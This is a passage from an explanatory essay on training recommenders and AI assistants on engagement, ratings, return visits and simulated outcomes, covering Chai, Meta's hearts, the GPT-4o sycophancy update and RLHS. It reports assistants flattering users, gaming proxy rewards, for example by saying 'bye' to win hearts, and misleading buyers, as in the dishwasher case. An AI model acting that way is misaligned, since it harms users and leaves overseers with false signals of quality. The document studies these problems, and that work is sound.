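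Random assignment makes the increase credible, but the explanation is less certain. Only 18% of the treatment group saw a reminder video, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole effect came through the videos, they nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw one because of the campaign, which is a very large effect for a clip of under thirty seconds. Games also gained more than celebrity content. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people like the platform more.

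The sign of a feedback loop is that the effect of a change persists, and recommendations stay different, after the change is removed. An ordinary A/B test can understate this effect when both groups share one recommender, because data from treated users can also alter what the control group sees.

### When people return but don't benefit

A prediction can also be accurate about an outcome that isn't worth increasing. The sleep campaign kept people on the platform longer, so a team that rewards use would count it as a success, but users who should have been asleep might not.

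*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why users' behaviour can't show whether a platform is good for them. In its model, each person has inconsistent preferences. An impulsive side wants the next item, while a deliberate side weighs whether the time is well spent. A long session may mean that the items are valuable or only that they are hard to stop watching, and even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can't tell which from the session's length. In the model, a platform can keep raising engagement until the deliberate side suddenly decides to quit, so the team would see retention fall only after the damage was done.

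Experimental evidence suggests that habit and poor self-control both contribute to social media use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to cut their social media use for a limited time, and use stayed lower after the payments stopped. People also used social media less when they could set limits on their own future screen time. In their model, self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

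Defenders of retention reply that a person who keeps coming back, and especially one who keeps paying, has had many chances to leave, and that outsiders are badly placed to overrule the decision to stay. People do respond to quality. Bing's users came back less often when its search results got worse, and some platforms lost activity in the long run after promoting poorer content. Luo and colleagues also argue that habit doesn't explain their result. If it did, they reason, people would have repeated their old viewing, but the mix of videos changed, and people watched a larger share of what the platform offered in almost every category.

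This reply is strongest for products that people open with a task in mind. If a search engine answers questions badly, its users have a reason to go elsewhere. But an endless feed that gets better at matching what someone will watch at 2 a.m. may serve an impulse they would like to resist. Payment is better evidence of a product's value than a visit, since subscribing usually takes a deliberate decision, but it can also mislead. At Pandora, more advertising made the free version worse and so led more people to pay for the ad-free one.

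The 31% estimate implies that most use doesn't come from poor self-control, which makes retention informative about value. But it's an average over existing use, and a policy trained to raise retention may get its gains mainly from use that does come from poor self-control. One warning sign would be that use rises while more people set time limits, switch off notifications or report regret. A team has to collect these measures separately from retention.

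### What the remedies cost

The most common safeguard is to limit how far training can move the policy from the old one, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A limit also rules out real improvements that require a larger change to the policy. And if the predictor forecasts a benefit from a harmful change, a limit can reduce the harm but doesn't correct the error. If the podcast app sends reminders to only half its listeners, the average loss is 0.15 days instead of 0.3, and the forecast is still positive.

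Another approach is to train several predictors and average them, so that a policy can't win by exploiting the mistakes of just one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it, because the reward models make similar errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much the similarity costs. If J predictors have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent predictors would:

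J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, five predictors are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2.

Disagreement between the predictors doesn't reveal the errors they share. For example, five podcast predictors trained on the same logs would agree in overvaluing early sessions. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal such an error, so a team needs an outside measure of quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against a group of evaluators first improved at grade-school mathematics. With further training, the group's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

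Retraining the predictor on the new policy's results addresses the problem more directly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds, especially when they trained each new reward model on the combined data from all rounds so far. A little remained after the fourth round, and most methods improved little after the third. Restarting from the original policy each round was safest but left less room for improvement.

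The simulated labels arrived immediately, but if the podcast team needs six months to learn the true outcome, four rounds take two years. During each round, people use a policy whose predictor hasn't yet been trained on that policy's results. Retraining sooner, on forecasts instead of true outcomes, would only train the new predictor to repeat the old one's mistakes. Retraining also can't correct a poor choice of outcome, since more data on return visits only improves the forecast of return visits.

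A permanent holdout, a random group that stays on the old policy indefinitely, can detect failures that nobody anticipated. It has the drawbacks of any long test for as long as it runs. It also measures the combined effect of everything that has changed since it began, so it can reveal a decline but not the cause. The group has to be large. A platform with 10 million users that holds back 1% of them has a comparison group of 100,000. If 80% of users return each week, the smallest difference that a single week's comparison can detect is about 0.25 percentage points, several times larger than the retention gains that Kuaishou reported.

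The holdout also needs separate training data. In the sleep experiment, only 10% of users received the treatment, so they had limited influence on the shared recommender. With a 1% holdout, an old policy that keeps learning from everyone's behaviour gets 99% of its new data from users of the new policy, and the two groups grow more alike. Training the old policy only on the holdout's data avoids this, but leaves it with far less data, so part of any difference between the groups will reflect the amount of data rather than the change the team wanted to judge.

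## Assistants trained on ratings and return visits

Companies that run AI assistants collect much the same signals as companies that run recommenders, including how users rate answers, whether they ask for different ones, whether they keep talking, and whether they come back the next day. A company can train a model on these signals, use them in an A/B test to choose between versions, or just track them. Training influences a model most because it adjusts the model thousands of times toward whatever scores well on the signals. An A/B test only picks one of a few candidates, but repeating the test with every update can still shift the model far in one direction. Tracking affects the model only if someone acts on the results.

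### Chai's rewards for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its main goal is retention, which it defines as the share of new users who send a message on day 30. The company explains on its blog that testing a bad model for a month may drive users away, so it uses average conversation length as a proxy for retention.

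*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai trained on users' behaviour. A small language model wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. Users unknowingly supplied the labels. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking, or if the user didn't press the retry button to get a different reply. These signals are far more plentiful than ratings. On a typical day, Chai's users produced about 14 million retries and 700,000 star ratings.

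The company assigned separate groups of new users to one of three reward models, or to none, for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. The other two did much better, though with margins of about ±4.5 points, their results are too close to separate. Chai could easily have missed both, because it normally ran the month-long test only on reward models that beat the previous best on conversation length, and neither would have beaten the first. Three reward models are too few to establish a general rule, but conversation length was misleading here in much the same way as Thumbtack's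 same-day signal.

Long conversations may also be a poor sign elsewhere. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that people who had the longest conversations with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, returned less often. This is only a correlation, and some people may have tried Zo once at length out of curiosity and then moved on. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) warns that retention may not match what a chatbot's developers care about, but the measure it adds, average time spent per visitor, has the same weakness.

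Retention is a fairly natural goal for an entertainment app. Chai's users wanted an absorbing story, and they could judge whether they were getting one. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can't judge the answer as quickly.

### Meta trains on hearts

Meta tried a similar method on a general assistant, its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why they trained on hearts rather than other signals such as thumbs-up ratings, the tone of the user's next message, or whether the user returned the next day. Users leave hearts on only about one in a thousand replies, but Meta has enough users to collect plenty of them, and their meaning is clear.

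Hearts also had the strongest link to retention. New users who gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was linked to 5% higher odds. Han and colleagues adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but not for temperament. A cheerful person who already likes the app may well leave more hearts and also come back more, whatever the chatbot writes.

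The team trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict the chance of a heart. It then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on that prediction and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from offline tests.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
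|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The result in the last row arose because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes to users who had only just greeted it. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This reward led the model to cut conversations short, whereas critics usually worry that engagement rewards will make assistants prolong them.

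The other visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The reward model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones but very good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Predicting hearts this well didn't prevent the damage to helpfulness.

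Han and colleagues don't report whether retention rose. Their own figures suggest that any increase through hearts would have been tiny. A 28% gain on a base of 0.1% is 0.028 percentage points, while the 8% figure belongs to a difference of 10 points. Even if hearts caused people to return, the odds of returning would rise by about

8% × 0.028 / 10 ≈ 0.02%.

The true effect could be larger if the new tone pleased many people who never leave hearts, or negative if the weaker answers displeased them. Only a long test could show which. The paper lists retention as a possible future signal but describes it as much harder to predict, because any single reply affects it so little.

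### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the model's sycophancy to training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

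OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch this. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the people who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the testers' impressions and launched the model. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

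OpenAI's account says only that its A/B tests cover ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives more detail about usage. It reports that several candidates for the update reached the A/B test. According to four employees, people preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to flatter and to keep conversations going, but the company released it anyway.

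According to these accounts, OpenAI trained the model partly on ratings and chose which version to release partly on return visits. Neither account describes training a model on return visits. Removing ratings from training may not be enough to prevent sycophancy, because candidate models will still vary in how much they flatter, and an A/B test that favours daily returns may select the most flattering one. A sycophancy test before launch guards against flattery from both training and selection, provided that it measures the right behaviour.

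The backlash after HH's good early result doesn't establish a sign reversal, because OpenAI withdrew HH within days and nobody knows whether its users would have kept coming back. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the company went back to a version from March that was itself sycophantic, and that some people spent many hours a day with ChatGPT that spring and summer. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. For at least some users, frequent returns coincided with serious harm for months.

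### Return visits as a company goal

In its August 2025 statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It added that it had changed how it uses feedback since April and was improving its measures of long-term, real-world usefulness, which the statement doesn't describe.

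Commercial pressure can lead a company that tracks return visits to try to increase them. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model that outside experts judged safer. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Such a goal gives every team a reason to prefer whichever version brings more people back, even though it doesn't put return visits into a model's training.

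### Do people return to advice that helps them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, that varied the advice people received and compared the results. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

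People who talked to the approving chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated its answers 9% higher for quality and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Across 11 such models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

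The experiment doesn't show that people would prefer flattery to balanced advice, because it compared the approving chatbot with one instructed to find fault. Nobody established who was to blame in the 800 real conflicts either, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had no reason to. The other two experiments avoid this uncertainty about blame by using dilemmas in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. In those experiments, the approving answer reduced willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%, but the participants were only imagining themselves in the situation.

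All three experiments also measured intentions rather than behaviour. Participants stated their intentions within minutes of reading the advice, before they could see how it turned out. They may think less of the chatbot a month later if they follow the advice and a friend stops speaking to them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of such second thoughts in the ratings people give Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 rated conversations for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't really theirs, or act against their own values. A typical example of acting against one's values is sending a partner a message that Claude wrote in full, without changing it.

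Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share fell below average when the text suggested that people had actually acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements, but stayed above average when it suggested that they had adopted a false belief.

The low ratings are a rough form of hindsight rating, which someone gives once the consequences are known. They seem to support the idea that people revise their opinion of bad advice after trying it, but the result partly follows from how the researchers found the cases. The classifier often identified them by expressions of regret, such as a user writing that they should have trusted their intuition, and people who regret a conversation will rate it badly. Likewise, remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" helped to identify the false beliefs,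 and people who write that are likely to be pleased. The study shows that some users regret a conversation and others are content with a false belief, but it can't show how often people change their minds after acting on advice.

The risky conversations are also uncommon, so a company that looks only at its average rating would hardly notice them. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the classifier found a severe risk of false belief in about 1 in 1,300 and a severe risk of action against the user's values in about 1 in 6,000. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and health.

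Sharma and colleagues then tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models scores disempowering answers higher, as users did. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers the reward model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but training with a reward model that neither rewards nor penalises such answers won't remove them.

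In its summary of the study, Anthropic considers it a core part of the problem that people see these conversations differently afterwards than they do at the time. It proposes to look for patterns across a user's conversations, because its current safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time. Anthropic doesn't say in the summary whether it uses ratings or return visits to choose between versions of Claude.

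Evidence on frequent use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't show that the use harmed them. But it does mean a company can't take heavy use as a sign that someone is doing well.

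### The case for retention

Retention has advantages over ratings. People usually rate an answer before they have tried it, but they decide whether to come back next month after seeing some of the results.

Long-term retention is also harder to fake than a rating. Saying "bye" earned Meta's assistant heart reactions, but it would probably do nothing for retention over several months. At Chai, avoiding replies that people rejected improved retention more than keeping them talking did, which suggests that people come back partly because the product is good. OpenAI argues that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will keep paying for it. On this view, a company that tracks return visits over a long enough period has interests close to those of its users.

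These arguments are strongest for work that people do often and can check. A programmer, for example, has another task tomorrow and learns within minutes whether today's code runs.

### The case against it for advice

Retention figures can miss the harm done by bad personal advice. Some people never discover that advice was bad because they can't see what would have happened otherwise. The users in Anthropic's data who adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so tracking for longer whether they returned wouldn't reveal the harm. When someone asks about a quarrel, part of the harm from bad advice falls on the other person, whose wellbeing the assistant's retention figures don't measure.

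Good advice can also remove the reason to return. Suppose people ask an assistant how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Version A solves the problem for 60% of them and version B for 30%. Of those whose problem is solved, 40% return the next month with another question. Of the rest, 70% return, still looking for an answer.

retention with A = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 52%

retention with B = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 61%

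The less helpful version has retention nine points higher. But if good answers earned enough trust that 80% of satisfied users came back with other questions, A, the more helpful version, would have 76% retention and B 73%. So the better version has higher retention only when people whose problem is settled return more often than people whose problem isn't.

That is probably true for programmers but not for many people with a deposit dispute, who may not have another legal question for years. An average over all users can hide the difference. In Anthropic's sample, about 40% of conversations involved software development, while relationships and health each accounted for less than 8%. A company could find that better answers raise retention overall, and then train on retention in areas where better answers lower it.

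Separating the figures by subject would help, as would counting returns with a new question separately from returns with the same one. But someone managing diabetes has good reasons to keep coming back with the same problem, and someone who never returns may have been cured or may have given up. The logs look the same in both cases, so the company has to ask people how things turned out.

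## Training advice on simulated consequences

Asking people how an assistant's advice turned out takes months, and by then bad advice will have harmed some of them. A company can avoid both problems by having a model simulate what happens after the advice and rewarding the assistant for the simulated result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The method addresses a weakness of immediate ratings. People who rate advice before acting on it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess.

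### Foresight and hindsight

A hypothetical shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Model B is cheap, but its listing doesn't give the resolution, and only 20% of similar sets have 8K. Buying it is worth 100 points to the shopper if it has 8K and −100 if it doesn't. Model C certainly has 8K but costs more, so it is worth 60 points. The assistant can recommend C, or it can claim that B has 8K, which would leave the shopper 95% sure that B does.

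The foresight value is what the shopper expects to gain, given what they believe after the conversation:

foresight value of B = 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90.

C scores only 60, so training on the shopper's immediate impression rewards the false claim. The hindsight value uses the simulator's estimate of the facts in place of the shopper's belief:

hindsight value of B = 0.20 × 100 − 0.80 × 100 = −60.

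Now C wins. The shopper's belief still matters, but only because it determines what they buy.

This works only if the simulator's predictions don't assume that the assistant's claims are true. If its prompt included the conversation, the simulator might also assign a 95% probability to B having 8K, and the false claim would again be worth 90 points. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

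They argue that even an inaccurate simulator is useful, because the assistant can't influence its errors and so has no reason to try. That is right about deception, but the assistant can still exploit the errors by influencing what people choose. If the simulator wrongly gives every television of one brand 8K resolution, the assistant can score well by steering everyone to that brand, which is ordinary overoptimisation. The person or model giving the rating also still sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming manner may still raise the rating.

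The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N periods changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount rate and D is the largest possible difference in reward within one period. With γ at 0.9 per month and D at 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 2.5 after a year and 0.7 after two years. It covers only what happens after the simulation stops, and says nothing about errors in the simulated part.

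### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each option has a price and eight features, such as a television's screen type, the freshness of a restaurant's fish or a course's certificate. Each feature can be present, absent or unspecified, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations for each type of product. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the assistant about them.

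A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, if anything, and said which shop had served it better. In ordinary training it chose between the shops immediately, while in RLHS it first learned how the purchase had turned out. Each small Llama model used as an assistant was trained on 10,000 such comparisons. Liang and colleagues call the ordinary version reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a language model supplied the feedback in both versions.

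With partial hindsight, the customer learns only how their own choice turned out. With full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, the customer receives all the outcome information. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, since people rarely find out much about the television they didn't buy, but it lets the assistant exploit what the customer doesn't learn. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain because they didn't know they had paid $180 more than necessary.

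The table shows results for one assistant, Llama-2-7B, with simulated customers. Satisfaction is the immediate rating, rescaled, and true utility measures how well the purchase met the customer's needs.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

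A company that chose between these assistants based on immediate satisfaction would pick the harmful one by a wide margin. The results in the table come from a method that generates new answers during training. Immediate feedback did less damage under a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, where the true utility was −0.51.

The last row is encouraging because the method worked even when the simulator was no more capable than the assistant. However, whether a television has 8K is among the easiest outcomes to predict, so a weak simulator may do much worse on harder questions.

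### The test with real people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop in 10 scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

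| | Immediate feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they did not reveal that one assistant was much worse. The ratings correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the RLHS assistant but not among those who used the worse one, probably because the RLHS assistant's answers gave people a more accurate idea of what they were buying. RLHS also did not lower immediate satisfaction here, although it had lowered it considerably among the simulated customers.

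These effects are large, and random assignment makes them credible for this task. But the evidence is narrower than a study with 200 participants would usually provide. The researchers generated the assistants' answers in advance, so a hundred people judged the same answers from one assistant in only ten scenarios. The significance tests treated the participants as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Participants also didn't spend their own money or have to live with the television.

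A separate study compared the simulated customer with people. In all ten scenarios, most of the 30 people who compared two shops preferred the same one as the language model. With only ten scenarios, though, the true agreement rate could still be about 74%. The model's decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time.

Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after RLHS. A measure of how far answers shift to suit the user's preferences fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with RLHS, so the training did little to reduce this form of sycophancy.

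### From televisions to careers

The researchers could look up the right answer in a hidden table of product features as soon as a participant made a choice. No such table exists for someone who asks whether to leave their job. The result of leaving or staying depends on employers, savings, health and what the person does next, and nobody will observe how the other choice would have turned out.

Suppose leaving a job is worth 10 points to people who find a new one within three months and −14 to those who don't. The simulator predicts an 80% chance of finding one in that time, but the real chance is 50%.

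simulated value of leaving = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 14 = +5.2

true value of leaving = 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 14 = −2

The assistant would learn to tell people to leave their jobs, and it could do so while being completely honest about everything it knew. Running more simulations wouldn't correct the estimate, and only records of real job searches could show that it was wrong.

Health advice has the same problem, often with a longer delay. The rating is also harder to trust, because reading that a treatment left you tired for a year is different from living through it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions with many stages, and that people with different tolerance for risk may judge the same outcome differently. They expect the method to improve as models get better at predicting the world. That seems likely where the relevant knowledge is written down, but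 a model can't be expected to work out from general knowledge how a particular employer or spouse will react.

RLHS is therefore best suited to advice whose results follow from facts that the simulator can check but the user can't, such as whether an insurance policy covers a particular treatment. It should also help discourage false promises in other areas, but it can't establish which career advice is good.

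### Simulating the rest of the conversation

It is easier to simulate the next few minutes than the next few years. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by what happens later in the same conversation. A language model plays the user, continues the conversation from that reply several times, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. Each conversation scores

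task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement,

where λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write more. Task success depends on the job. For code it is whether the program passes its tests, and for a document it is how closely the result resembles a reference text. Another language model rates engagement.

In one case, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one immediately and, without asking, made it convert everything to lower case and drop common words. The user objected, but the final program was still wrong. The trained model first asked what the user wanted, and its program passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the original model's reply because it looked more complete, but the trained model's reply was preferred when the next two or three turns were taken into account.

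Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. They found that looking two turns ahead balanced quality and computation well. Compared with the same model prompted to ask questions, the trained model raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. The 18.5% gain in task performance the paper highlights is relative, and the absolute gains are a few percentage points.

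The researchers then asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the model that was only prompted to ask questions, and one participant complained that it kept repeating its questions.

Training also made the model ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10% for the original model, and on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

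Looking ahead like this could teach an assistant to ask about someone's savings before advising them to resign. But the simulation ends with the conversation, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the person is better off a year later. Rewarding an adviser for engagement is also risky, given what happened when chatbot companies trained on it, although the length penalty discourages needlessly long conversations.

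### Simulated users are too agreeable

An assistant trained on simulated conversations may learn to deal with the simulator rather than with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another, of the same size, was further trained on what real people wrote to chatbots.

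In the user study, 283 people compared two assistants side by side on writing tasks for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the role-play-trained one.

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators not used in its training. Language models scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

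| Assistant trained with | Tested with simple role-play | Tested with real-message simulator | Tested with a second real-message simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Simple role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with varied personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Real-message simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Simple role-play raised the score by 20 points with the simulator used in training but by only 12 with the others. The real-message simulator raised it by about 20 points or more with every simulator. So the gains from role-play shrink with unfamiliar users, and the remaining gain was too small for real people to notice.

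On a benchmark built from real conversations, assistants trained with larger role-playing simulators did not do significantly better than those trained with smaller ones, so the problem with role-playing models is apparently not a lack of fluency. A larger real-message simulator did produce a better assistant.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who used a role-playing simulator and still pleased real users on similar writing tasks. Their simulator imitated the style of the user's earlier messages, and their reward included a comparison with a reference text. Either may have helped. Suh and colleagues tested only the simplest role-playing simulator on people, and their margin of error does not rule out a gain of a few points. Training with a role-playing simulator can therefore work, but a high score against the simulator is poor evidence that the training succeeded.

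Other studies describe how simulated users differ from real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model simulating a person searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Better prompts shortened the messages but didn't make the behaviour realistic; only changing the model itself did. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that one GPT simulator reacted much less than real users when an assistant challenged their position, though another GPT simulator and two based on Claude came closer to how real users reacted. Training on real messages makes simulators more realistic, but *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that it also makes them harder to adapt to new kinds of user.

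For advice, what people decide matters more than how they write. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated decisions with real ones in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. The simulator received a real conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages in the same way.

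Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Messages that weighed up the purchase made up 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Where a real customer wrote that they were busy, the simulated one asked about the price. The simulator matched paying customers more closely, though it also made them deliberate more than they really had.

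Telling the simulator that it may lose interest, the obvious fix, made it accurate on average. But it became too resistant for people who later paid, and the gap in error between payers and non-payers hardly changed. The simulator predicted more people walking away without getting better at predicting which ones would, a failure that a test of average behaviour would have missed.

The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated customers weighed up the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. Chen didn't train a sales agent on the simulator, but one trained that way would probably learn to pitch too much. The study covers parents using one service in one country to find matches for their adult children, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

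The same error could distort advice that takes effort to follow. Suppose a strict exercise plan is worth 10 points to people who keep to it and a gentle one is worth 5. If 80% of simulated people keep to the strict plan and 90% to the gentle one, the strict plan looks better, averaging 8 points per person against 4.5. If the real figures are 30% and 70%, the gentle plan is better, averaging 3.5 points against 3.

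### Simulated outcomes and recorded ones

Unlike a predictor fitted to real outcomes, a simulator can test two different pieces of advice on the same imaginary person and compare the results. With a real person, we can see the result of only one. A simulator can also test advice that nobody has given before without harming anyone, and it can include people who never appear in the company's logs, such as a friend the user has quarreled with.

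Simulation is also fast, so a company can train on long-term outcomes without waiting for them to happen. It can simulate ten thousand purchases in days, whereas following ten thousand real career changes would take years.

A predictor fitted to real outcomes can pick up facts that nobody thought to put in a simulator, such as how often people abandon a diet in the third week. The company can also measure the errors in its forecasts. Chen could locate the simulator's error only because the payment records showed which customers had bought. However, real outcomes take time to observe, the data can be confounded, and they don't cover advice that nobody has tried.

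Outcome predictors could borrow an idea from RLHS and receive only the person's circumstances and what they decided to do. A predictor that receives the whole conversation may give a high forecast to confident advice, because people in the old data who received confident advice often did well. The assistant could then raise the forecast by sounding confident. Leaving out the conversation would make this harder, though the predictor would miss any benefit from how the assistant explained things.

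### Using scarce outcomes to choose between policies

A company may have plenty of quick feedback but little data on long-term outcomes. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, NeurIPS 2025) proposes using the quick feedback to train a small family of policies, and the scarce long-term feedback to choose among them for each user.

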